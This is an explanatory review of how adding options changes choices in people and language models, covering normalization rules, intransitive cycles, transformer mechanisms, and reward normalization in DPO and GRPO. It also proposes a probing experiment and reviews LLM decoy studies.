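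Unlike the range rule, pairwise normalization responds to how much an option wins by, so a small change in ratings can end a cycle. For example, raising X's rating for quiet from 3 to 3.3 makes X better than both of the others. Landry and Webb prove that in any cycle among three such options, each choice must favour the option that wins on more attributes. They report that in a 1954 experiment by May, 17 of 62 people showed this kind of cycle when choosing between hypothetical spouses, and none showed the opposite kind. A rule that counts wins predicts cycles in the same direction, so May's result supports comparison by attribute but doesn't show which rule people use.

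With two attributes, the basic rule cannot produce a cycle. Option x beats option y if

x_1/(x_1 + y_1) + x_2/(x_2 + y_2) > y_1/(x_1 + y_1) + y_2/(x_2 + y_2).

Multiplying both sides by (x_1 + y_1)(x_2 + y_2) and cancelling leaves x_1x_2 > y_1y_2. The product of the two attributes is therefore a utility, so choices among any set of options are consistent as long as the chooser sees them two at a time.

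Strong stochastic transitivity can still fail. A = (4, 2) and B = (2, 4) tie, because both products are 8. An improved A, with ratings of (5, 2), beats the original by 0.111 but beats B by only 0.095. At a slope of 20, the improved version would be chosen 90% of the time over the original and 87% of the time over B, but strong transitivity requires at least 90% over B too. In a similar example from L. J. Savage, recounted by He and Natenzon, a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony still can't decide when the bicycle gets a bell, but immediately prefers the bicycle with a bell to the one without. They also cite an experiment in which a lottery that dominated one of two equally attractive lotteries was chosen over it 95% of the time, but over the other only 78% of the time.

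He and Natenzon model the pattern by making choice probability depend on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the two options are. Similar options are easier to compare, so the same difference in utility has a larger effect on choice.

Adding D = (4, 1) to A and B gives A a score of 2.17, B 2.13 and D 1.70. At a slope of 20, A's share of choices rises from 50% to 66% and D's is close to zero, which is closer to how real decoys behave. Adding D can also reverse a preference: if B were (2, 4.1), it would beat A by 0.011 without D and lose to A by 0.018 with D.

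The rule also predicts that a worse decoy works better. Lowering D's second rating to 0.5 widens A's lead from 0.033 to 0.078. Landry and Webb cite experiments with this result, but Huber and colleagues found that moderate and extreme decoys raised the target's share by about the same amount.

How someone describes the attributes can matter as much as which options are available. If one job scores 6 for security and another scores 4, the contrast is 0.2. Splitting security into two halves, with scores of 3 and 3 against 2 and 2, doubles the contrast to 0.4, though neither job has changed. Landry and Webb report that people give an attribute more weight when researchers divide it in two.

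### Testing the attribute rules on people

Most decoy experiments test only a few positions for the third option, so many different models can fit their results. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested 100 positions in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*. Volunteers first estimated the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each house twice. They then ranked three houses at a time, each shown with an asking rent, from best to worst value for money. One house was cheap and modest and another was expensive and attractive, but both had the same ratio of asking rent to estimated value. The third had one of ten levels of quality and one of ten levels of price. Because people ranked all three, the researchers could see how people compared the first two even when the third was the best.

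Among the 189 people in the analysis, preference shifted towards a house when the third house was clearly worse than it, and away from a house when the third was clearly better. The compromise effect appeared, but the similarity effect did not. The shifts were small, averaging about three to five percentage points, and only 22% of people showed all three classic effects in the usual direction. Still, a single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variance in the map, which suggests one underlying cause.

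Dumbalska and colleagues explain the map with an adaptive-gain model. It passes each attribute value through an S-shaped curve centred on the menu's average:

u(x_n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_n − m_n − c_n)/b)).

Here m_n is the average of attribute n over the menu, c_n shifts the centre of the curve, and b sets how gradual the curve is. The model then takes a weighted sum over attributes and applies a softmax. Values near the centre fall on the steep part of the curve, where small differences have the largest effect. Adding D to A and B lowers the average of the second attribute from 3 to 2.33, which raises the normalized value of A's poor rating more than that of B's good one. With b at 1, no shift and equal weights, A scores 1.078 and B 1.050. The three flats also form a cycle, in which each winner leads by 0.028.

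This model fitted the choices decisively better than range normalization or plain division by the average of the attribute. It did not beat pairwise normalization or a divisive rule that first raises values to a power, so the experiment can't identify the exact formula. But all three rules compress differences within each attribute before adding them up, and all three can put the flats in a cycle (the power rule does so with an exponent of 2, for example). The experiment did not test for cycles directly, because the houses had only two attributes and people always saw three houses at a time.

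Daviet and Webb (2023) ran a more pointed test in *A test of attribute normalization via a double decoy effect*, adding a second decoy whose attributes lay inside the range already on the menu. If people scale attributes by their range, this decoy should not affect choices between the original options. In the example, adding E = (2, 3) to A, B and D changes no minimum or maximum, so A's lead over B under the range rule stays at 0.33. Under pairwise normalization, the lead shrinks from 0.033 to 0.029, because B dominates E and gains slightly more than A from the comparison.

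Daviet and Webb found that the second decoy reduced the share of the target, the option the first decoy was meant to help, relative to its competitor. The drop was larger among people who had already shown a decoy effect. This is good evidence against strict range scaling. But individuals varied much more than the researchers had expected, so one formula may not describe everyone. A model that applies divisive normalization to attributes fitted better than either range scaling or a standard logit model, in these choices and in a separate set.

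### Cycles with only two attributes

The best-known experiment on intransitive choice is a problem for basic pairwise normalization. Tversky used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. He expected some people to ignore a small difference in probability and take the larger prize, but to choose the gamble more likely to win when the difference was large.

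He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose early choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made every choice 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One student explained that he took the higher payoff when neighbouring gambles differed little in probability, but took the better chance of winning between the extremes because their probabilities differed a lot. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

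Tversky selected these people for the pattern, so the result shows that it can occur but not how common it is. Basic pairwise normalization can't produce the pattern, because it ranks two-attribute gambles by the product of their attribute values.

The adaptive-gain model can produce a cycle of this kind if the attributes have different weights. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, b is 1, and the options are (1, 5), (2, 3.4) and (3, 1.8). In each neighbouring pair, the advantage on the second attribute is worth 0.152 and the advantage on the first is worth 0.147, so the option that is better on the second attribute wins. Between (1, 5) and (3, 1.8), the second attribute's advantage is worth 0.266 and the first's is worth 0.277, so (3, 1.8) wins. This reversal happens because the difference on the second attribute is larger and lies further into the flat part of the curve, which lets the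 first attribute's greater weight determine the choice. Dumbalska and colleagues needed unequal weights to fit their data, because people gave quality more weight than price.

### When an intransitive rule makes fewer mistakes

A rule that produces cycles may still be a good one to use. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, propose a process called selective integration. The chooser compares two options one attribute at a time, shrinks the lower of the two values, and then adds each value to its option's running total. If the chooser halves the lower value, Y beats X by 5.5 to 4.5 in the example of the flats, and the usual cycle follows.

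Shrinking the lower score on each attribute discards information, so it can make choices worse but not better when the totals are exact. It can improve choices when noise enters after the chooser has weighed each attribute. Suppose one job candidate scores 7, 6 and 4 on three attributes and another scores 5, 5 and 5, so the first is better by 17 to 15. If noise with a standard deviation of 4 disturbs the difference between the totals, the chooser picks the better candidate 69% of the time. Halving the lower score on each attribute changes the totals to 15 and 10, and with the same noise the chooser picks the better candidate 89% of the time.

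Shrinking the lower value on each attribute can lead the chooser to reject an option that is better overall but wins on fewer attributes. A candidate with scores of 8, 4 and 4 beats the one with three 5s by 16 to 15, but loses by 12 to 12.5 when the lower score on each attribute is halved. In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, where better options usually won on more attributes, shrinking the lower value improved choices overall when late noise was high. It helped less when noise affected the values before the chooser compared them.

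Experiments tested the idea by showing people a rapid sequence of paired bars, with each pair representing the scores of two candidates. In the first experiment, 28 people saw nine pairs per trial and had to say which candidate had the higher average. When the averages were equal, 61% to 63% of choices went to the candidate who had the higher score in more of the pairs. This held for every comparison in a cycle, so people tended to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In another experiment, which repeated the same three comparisons many times, 11 of 21 people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

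A mixture of consistent rankings could explain some of this, since it can produce a cycle whose three probabilities average up to two thirds. The averages in the first experiment were below that limit, and only three of the 21 people in the later experiment failed a test based on it. Tsetsos and colleagues consider that test too conservative for their task. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility framework*, a reply to their work, shows that selective integration can be interpreted as a random utility model. The experiments establish that people favour the more frequent winner, but they are weaker evidence that individuals hold intransitive preferences.

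Pairwise normalization could explain the cycles in these experiments, but not why people were 23 percentage points more accurate when the better candidate was also the more variable one. Selective integration predicts a preference for variable candidates because the chooser shrinks the lower score in each comparison. A variable candidate's high scores count in full, and its low scores lose less from shrinking. If the lower score is halved, scores of 8 and 2 beat scores of 5 and 5 by 9 to 7.5. Pairwise normalization favours the steady candidate instead, because the contrast between 5 and 2 is larger than the contrast between 8 and 5.

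The word "optimal" in the title depends on an assumption about what brains can do. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that amplifying both inputs strongly enough would overcome late noise without discarding anything, but they think this would take too much energy. In their data, people with more late noise also shrank the losing values more, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81 across four experiments. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports a similar but weaker relation in another task. Both results fit the idea that people adjust the process to their own noise. However, the process helps only on average over ordinary choices, and a trader who deliberately picked options like X, Y and Z could still exploit a chooser who uses this process.

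### What each rule allows

The table assumes softmax choice with a fixed slope. "Yes" and "fails" mean that some menus produce the result, not that every menu does.

| Rule | Can a third option reverse a preference? | IIA | Regularity | Cycles among pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores learned from past rewards | No, but the ranking may be wrong | Holds | Holds | No |
| Divisive, one value per option | No | Fails | Fails if noise is low | No |
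| Range, attribute by attribute | Yes | Fails | Fails if noise is low | Yes, with three or more attributes |
| Pairwise, basic version | Yes | Fails | Fails if noise is low | Yes, with three or more attributes |
| Adaptive gain | Yes | Fails | Fails if noise is low | Yes, even with two attributes if their weights differ |

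## What normalized value would look like inside a language model

Language models rescale and compare numbers at almost every step, and most of this is unrelated to how good an option is. The output softmax, the rescaling of activations inside the network, attention, and training on relative rewards are all easy to mistake for value normalization. None of them is designed to rescale an option's value by the values of the other options, although some could contribute to a computation that does.

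### Operations that resemble normalization

The output softmax has the same form as the divisive formula, with exp(u_i/τ) replacing an option's value and s set to zero. As under Luce's rule, adding an option lowers the others' probabilities but leaves the odds between them unchanged if their logits stay the same. A drop in an option's choice probability is therefore not evidence that its value has shrunk.

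A single logit can mislead as well. Buchanan and Foster write the logit for option i in prompt x as

u_i(x) = κV_i(x) + ζ(x),

where V_i is the option's utility, κ converts utility into logits, and ζ(x) is a term that all tokens share in that prompt. The shared term cancels whenever we compare two options in the same prompt. An option's logit can therefore fall when its rival improves without any change in preference, and only the gap between two logits is informative. Buchanan and Foster assume that κ is the same for every prompt. Divisive normalization would break this assumption, because κ would in effect shrink as the menu got better.

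Rescaling also happens inside the network. For each token, a transformer (the design behind most current language models) keeps a vector of several thousand activations, and each layer rescales the vector before using it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides each of the d activations by their root mean square,

x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d),

and then multiplies it by a learned weight. Layer normalization, an older method, subtracts the average first. Both pool over the features of one token and not over options. If options A and B occupy different tokens, B's value does not enter A's divisor.

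A token after the menu could be an exception, because its vector might store the values of several options. Those values would then share a divisor, much as they do in Webb and colleagues' flexible formula when β is 2. The effect would probably be small. If the vector holds values of 10 and 8 among 4,096 other activations of typical size 1, adding a third value of 7 raises the divisor by only 0.6%. The last RMSNorm, just before the network computes the logits, scales all the logit gaps by the same factor, so it can strengthen or weaken a preference but not reverse it.

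Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. At position t it computes a weighted average,

output_t = (sum over positions s of a_ts z_s),

where z_s is a vector computed from token s and the weights a_ts add up to 1. If B's tokens give weight to A's tokens, A's value can reach B's vector, and later layers could subtract it or divide by it. Value normalization in a transformer would almost certainly depend on attention, but the presence of attention does not show that any normalization takes place.

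Because attention weights add up to a fixed total, they can also produce an effect that looks like normalization. Suppose the token that produces the answer gives half its weight to each of two options, or a third to each of three. Going from two options to three then cuts the contribution of each original option by a third, however bad the new option is. An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the number of options fixed and varying how good one of them is.

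### Why the order of the options matters

Most language models use causal attention, which means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Its activations are a function of the text so far:

h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t).

If a prompt lists A before B, the activations at A's tokens are identical whether B is worth $1 or $1,000, but the activations at B's tokens can depend on A. Any menu effect at the options' own tokens must therefore run from earlier options to later ones, so swapping A and B swaps which one can be affected. Only tokens after the whole menu can combine all the values. The parietal neurons had no such restriction, since a target in any position could suppress the response to the others.

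In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much this restriction affects reading comprehension. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and four possible answers. Average accuracy was 69% when the passage came first and 55% when it came last, where the answers' tokens could not draw on it. Models without the causal restriction showed little or no gap. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the answers to the passage, accuracy fell to 42%. When they put the passage last and repeated the answers after it, accuracy rose from 55% to 63%.

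These tasks involve facts rather than preferences, but they show that models rely heavily on information stored at the options' own tokens, and that later tokens supply only part of the information missing there. They also suggest that when a prompt lists the menu twice, the second list is a good place to look for normalized value, because every option in it can draw on the whole menu. Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also draw on the whole menu, and it halved the gap between the two orders.

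The order of options can affect a model's choice for reasons unrelated to value. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that causal attention favours early tokens whatever their content, and that the bias grows with depth. Removing the causal restriction does not by itself prevent order effects. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model that does not generate text token by token, quotes a note in the code of a system called Laya, which reports that five identical options received logits with a spread of 3.59. Laya's code also contains an unused layout that gives every option the same position numbers and blocks attention between options. In that layout, the representations of an option's tokens could not depend on its place in the list or on the other options.

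### Relative rewards in training

Developers often train language models on human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r(x,y) that predicts these picks. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which is Luce's rule for two options with exp(r) as the value of each. It simplifies to

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2).

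Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 1 and 0 predict that people will prefer the first answer 73% of the time, and so do scores of 11 and 10. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the possible answers. When training penalises departures from an earlier reference model, that policy is

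π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A constant c multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so it cancels.

This training constrains the gaps between scores but not their overall level, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Changing a gap does change them. Scores of 1 and 0 predict that the higher-scored option will be preferred 73% of the time, while scores of 2 and 0 predict 88%. Divisive normalization changes the gaps, so the freedom to shift all the scores equally is no reason to expect it.

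Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that the overall level of a reward model's scores for a prompt is useful in practice. In principle, that level could be arbitrary, with every answer to one prompt scored near 100 and every answer to another near 0. In their test, six reward models each selected the best 30% of about 1,500 answers to 378 prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the selection worse for all six, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a five-level helpfulness scale. Three of the six had learned only from comparisons, so this kind of training had not erased the level. But on another dataset, scores varied considerably from prompt to prompt while human ratings did not, which suggests that the level reflects more than quality.

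Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, makes rewards relative in a more direct way. The model produces a group of answers to each prompt, and the training program converts each reward R_i into an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0.9 and 1.0, so the two groups have the same effect on training. Subtracting the mean would be enough to make these groups match. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in spread, so rewards of 0.1 and 1.0 become −1 and 1 too. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that normalizing a group of two preserves only the sign of the difference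 between the rewards.

If each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, subtracting the mean makes the update less noisy without changing what training aims for. Subtracting a constant baseline b changes the expected update by b times the total change in the probabilities of all possible answers, which is zero because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The group mean is not quite a constant, because it includes the answer's own reward. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting it has the same effect as subtracting the average of the other answers' rewards, apart from a fixed factor.

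The division does change the aim. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised it for giving extra weight to questions on which all the answers earn similar rewards, typically because the questions are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick explain that when answers are either right or wrong and groups are large, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2.0 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%. A small improvement on a question with a 5% success rate therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one with a 50% success rate. The function always rises with p, so training still favours right answers over wrong ones on every question, but the trade-off between questions changes.

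Liu and colleagues trained a model without the division and found that its wrong answers were much shorter, with no loss of performance. They also removed a second term, which divides by the length of the answer, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation. Later evidence is mixed:

- The training method in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, leaves the division out.
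- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement without it when rewards are graded instead of right or wrong.
- *GDPO* (2026) trained models on several rewards at once. Without the division, a small model never produced the correct format, compared with 76% of the time with it.
- Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division speeds up learning, but they found no significant difference between normalization methods in a model with 7 billion parameters.

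In GRPO, the model writes each answer in a group without seeing the others, so it is not choosing from a set of options, and the groups exist only during training. GRPO can affect which answers the model learns to favour, but it does not require the network to rescale the value of one option by that of another.

Training that keeps only the sign of the difference in reward between answers could teach a model the wrong ranking when rewards are noisy. Suppose one answer always earns 0.4, while another earns 1 45% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.45. In groups of two, the steady answer beats the risky one 55% of the time, so training will favour it even though it earns less on average. The resulting ranking would be mistaken but consistent, like the one a chooser gets from scaling by past rewards.

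But some rewards depend on the rest of the group, such as a bonus for being different from the other answers. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean from these rewards makes training reward an answer for lowering the others' rewards. They tested this on opinion questions, where the goal was to match the distribution of human answers. With groups of two, GRPO made the model converge on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method reduced the error to 0.08.

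### Whether a network has reason to normalize

The efficiency argument for brains assumes that precision takes energy and that neurons' firing is limited and noisy. Neither constraint applies to a language model in the same form. A computer uses about as much energy to multiply large numbers as small ones, and the model produces nearly the same logits each time it receives the same prompt. Randomness enters mainly when the model samples a token. The model can reduce the resulting errors by making all its logit gaps larger, and there is no fixed ceiling on their size.

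Activations in a language model are still limited in some ways. RMSNorm fixes the overall size of each vector, so one feature can grow only if others shrink, much as it would under a ceiling on total firing. Computers also round activations, which makes it useful for a network to subtract what the options have in common, but not to divide by it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so 100.1 and 100.2 both become 100. Subtracting 100 before rounding would keep them distinct, but dividing by 100 would not, because 1.001 and 1.002 both round to 1.

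Preference training does not supply the missing reason either. An entropy cost leads to divisive normalization only if the price of precision rises with the value of the menu. In the policy formula above, β plays the part of that price, and developers normally use one value of β for every prompt. The log-odds between two answers are

ln(π_ref(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)) + (r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))/β.

The log-odds don't depend on the menu if neither the reference model's odds nor the reward gap does. The efficiency argument therefore gives only weak grounds for expecting divisive normalization in a language model. A model might still learn menu-dependent choice by imitating text from people who choose that way, but imitation would not favour any particular formula.

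### What would count as evidence

If the network normalizes value by division, a probe's reading of a fixed option's value should fall as its rival improves. The reading could also fall because the network subtracts the menu's average. Subtraction lowers every option's reading by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, whereas division narrows the gaps. Division should therefore fit the fall better than subtraction on menus that the researchers did not use to fit either formula.

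The pattern should also appear whichever option comes first. An effect that appears in only one order may result from causal attention or position bias. Finally, changing the value that the probe reads inside the network should change the model's choices as the formula predicts. Without this result, the probe may have found information that the model does not use.

### An experiment

An open-weight model, whose activations and logits researchers can record, would allow all of these tests in one design.

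1. Measure the values of a few hundred outcomes through choices between pairs, and include "nothing happens" as the zero point. Division needs a zero, because adding 50 to every value changes the result, but utilities fitted to choices do not come with one. Most outcomes should contain no numbers, so that the probe cannot succeed just by tracking amounts.
2. Train a linear probe on outcomes presented alone, as *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does with tasks, and do not retrain it. A probe trained across menus to predict fixed values would favour whatever part of the signal the menu does not affect, which would bias the test against normalization.
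3. Build menus in which A is worth 60, B is worth 40 and C is worth 20, 45, 55 or 100. Use many different outcomes for each value, and present each menu in all six orders.
4. List the menu twice in each prompt. Take the reading for each option at the end of its second description, after checking that the probe still works there.
5. Record the log-odds of A over B from the logits at the answer.

The table shows what each kind of coding predicts. Each entry gives the reading for A, with A's lead over B in brackets. The divisive row uses K = 100, s = 10 and weights of 1, and the range row runs from 0 to 100.

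| Coding | C = 20 | C = 45 | C = 55 | C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 60 (20) | 60 (20) | 60 (20) | 60 (20) |
| Menu average subtracted | 20 (20) | 12 (20) | 8 (20) | −7 (20) |
| Divisive | 46 (15.4) | 39 (12.9) | 36 (12.1) | 29 (9.5) |
| Range | 100 (50) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 33 (33) |

The pattern across each row matters more than the numbers, because a probe's units are arbitrary. A's lead over B is more useful than the separate readings, because anything that shifts all the readings equally, such as a more cheerful prompt, cancels out. Under divisive coding, the lead shrinks steadily as C improves. Under range coding, it doubles when C rises from 20 to 45, stays the same while C lies between A and B, and drops when C becomes the best option. If the divisor contains only the best option's value, as seemed to be the case in people's snack choices, nothing changes until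 C passes 60. A constant lead would limit how strong the effect of division could be, but would not rule it out, because a very large s makes divisive coding look like absolute coding.

If choices depend on these readings through a softmax, divisive coding also predicts that the log-odds of A over B will be 38% lower when C is worth 100 than when it is worth 20. Absolute and subtractive coding predict no change.

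Three checks would rule out simpler explanations:

- Present C as something another person received, not as an option. If the readings for A and B change just as much, the cause is the text and not the menu.
- Measure the activations along random directions at the same tokens. If they shrink as much as the value readings do, general rescaling could explain the result.
- Compare the readings at the first option in the first list. They must be the same whatever follows, so any difference points to an error in the code.

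Intervening on the network can then test whether the model uses the readings. The test replaces A's reading in a menu where C is worth 20 with A's reading from a menu where C is worth 100, changing only the component along the probe's direction and holding the readings for B and C fixed. Under divisive coding, A's reading falls from 46 to 29, below B's 31, so the model should now prefer B to A, although it prefers A to B in both original menus. Subtractive and range coding also predict a reversal, but absolute coding predicts no change. Ok and Lee used a similar substitution to give the answers' tokens information about the passage, and it raised accuracy by 6 points on average.

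Blocking attention from the tokens for A and B to those for C can show how C affects the other options. With this attention blocked, the readings for A and B should stop depending on C. The answer token should still be able to attend to C, so that the model can choose it.

The readings might not match the choices. Monkeys' preferences between juices stayed the same when their neurons adapted to a new range of offers, and a later layer of a language model could similarly undo a rescaling. If the readings follow the divisive row but the substitution doesn't affect choice, the model is probably using some other record of the options' values to choose.

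## How added options change a language model's choices

Most of what researchers know about menu dependence in language models comes from experiments that add an option to a prompt and record how the model's choice between the others changes. Early experiments used decoys from marketing research. Later ones test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) directly by measuring how much the added option changes the log-odds of choosing one original option over another.

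### Early decoy experiments

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) adapted the beer experiment of Huber and colleagues to frying pans, phones, cars and property. In the control prompts, the model chose between a more expensive, higher-quality product and a cheaper, lower-quality one. The other prompts added a third option, the decoy, that one product (the target) dominated and the other did not. The bias score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score violates regularity. The researchers compared base models, trained only to continue text, with versions further trained to follow instructions.

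| Model | Further training | Change in share, dearer target (points) | Change in share, cheaper target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | −15 | −17 |
| text-DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | None | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | None | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | +24 | −3 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that further training introduces or amplifies human-like bias, but part of the increase has a simpler explanation. A model whose choices don't depend on what the options say, such as one that always takes the last option, picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores −17 points. GPT-3 scored −15 and −17, and the researchers report that it chose the last option almost every time. The rise from there to scores near zero probably means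 that the trained model's choices had begun to depend on the content of the options.

Each large positive score comes mostly or entirely from one of the two targets. An attraction effect should help whichever product dominates the decoy, but Mistral Instruct gained only for the more expensive target and Flan-T5 only for the cheaper one. Flan-T5 had no room to gain for the more expensive one because it chose that product nearly every time even without a decoy. GPT-4, which saw one unrelated example question first, gained 38 points for the more expensive target and a statistically insignificant 5 for the cheaper one. For comparison, the average gain among Huber and colleagues' students was 9.2 points.

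In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) balanced the options more carefully. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair recruiter and to treat two qualifications as equally important. One candidate for a nursing job has 3 years' experience of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, and a second has 6 and 3. The decoy has 2 and 5, so only the first candidate beats it on both. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates, because both models strongly favoured some positions or letters.

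The decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4, where the effect was larger on average. The exception was mechanical engineer, where the decoy raised the target's share only after it was given the same degree as the target. A long warning that explained the effect, gave an example and advised how to avoid it did not significantly reduce the effect in either model, but with only six occupations, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other jobs. Rewording the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

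Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the third candidate's qualifications across the whole grid. A decoy that the target dominated generally raised the target's share, and a decoy that the competitor dominated lowered it. Divisive normalization with one value per option can't produce this pattern. If the two qualifications matter equally, a decoy with 2 and 5 years is worth the same as one with 5 and 2. Adding either would bring the odds between the main candidates closer to even, so both would help whichever candidate was behind.

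Normalizing each attribute separately predicts the choices better, though not on every menu. With the decoy at 2 and 5, range normalization puts the first nurse ahead by 0.25 and pairwise normalization puts her ahead by 0.02. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect when the third candidate had 1 and 8. Range normalization predicts a tie between the original two there, while pairwise normalization puts the middle candidate ahead by 0.05. The researchers also tested "phantom" candidates, who were better than the target but ineligible because they lacked a work permit. These often raised the target's share too, though less consistently, whereas both rules predict that they would lower it. A phantom with 4 and 7 would put the target behind by 0.25 under range normalization and by 0.01 under pairwise normalization. A model that had learned from human text to favour such targets could show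 all three effects without normalizing anything.

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked for ratings instead of choices. Nine language models and 617 people rated the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. A piece of misinformation appeared with an unrelated article in the control condition and with a less plausible, obviously false article in the treatment condition. If the obviously false article works as a decoy, it should make the more plausible misinformation seem more credible. GPT-4o's rating of the more plausible misinformation rose on all three topics, from 3.02 to 3.51, 2.88 to 3.27, and 3.29 to 3.62. People showed no overall effect on any topic, although a few subgroups did.

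Contrast with a worse option can't explain all of this. On one of the three topics, hydroxychloroquine, GPT-4o rated the supposed decoy 3.57, higher than the misinformation it was meant to make look better. The results also depended on the format, as GPT-4o's three increases came from prompts that included the model's ratings from earlier searches. When each search had its own prompt, no model showed the effect on more than one topic, and GPT-3.5's ratings fell on all three. The paper names Claude 3 Sonnet as another susceptible model, but the mean ratings for that model are identical to those for Llama-3-70B in the other format, so they are unreliable.

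### Newer models and the human benchmark

Few published decoy tests cover models released in 2025 or 2026. The broadest recent one is reported in a one-page abstract, *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025). The researchers tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, and for repulsion, in which a decoy lowers the share of the option that dominates it. They report that the models consistently showed all four, though where each effect appeared differed somewhat from where it appears in people. Context also affected the models' responses when the researchers asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell from it whether newer models are more or less susceptible than GPT-4.

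Other recent work relies on the early results or varies something other than the options. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), which models how sellers might exploit AI shoppers, cites Itzhak and colleagues for decoy effects and describes those effects as consistent with human shifts of 20–30%. Those shifts are two to three times the average that Huber and colleagues found. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran 17 models through more than 80,000 shopping trials, varying ratings, prices and persuasive nudges. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models offered the same options chose premium products far more often when the prompt described the purchase as a special treat rather than a normal one.

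*Measuring the Machine* (2026) found menu dependence by accident while giving language models survey questions. When an answer that a model almost never chose was removed, the odds between the other answers repeatedly changed. The thesis illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might choose "very important" 84% of the time and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, and the log-odds between those two answers would fall from 2.48 to 1.61 nats. In other words, adding an unpopular answer raises the share of the most popular one, which violates regularity. Dividing by a larger total would lower that share.

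In people, the attraction effect that decoy experiments test for depends on how the options are presented. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, review experiments in which the effect vanished when researchers replaced numbers with pictures or verbal descriptions, including one that used a mouldy apple as the decoy. In a perceptual task, three of the six left-to-right orders of the options produced strong attraction and two produced strong repulsion. Hasan and colleagues then tested 2,293 people on six products, varying the order, the layout and whether numbers or graphs showed the attributes. The attraction effect was robust across these conditions, but its strength depended on the order and on the use of numbers or graphs.

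Pictures can produce the attraction effect if people see the attributes as amounts. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed about 1,500 people photographs of a big and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. Adding a partly filled big bottle raised the full big bottle's share of choices from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a partly filled small one raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. Decoys had the opposite effect with qualities that have no natural scale, such as colour.

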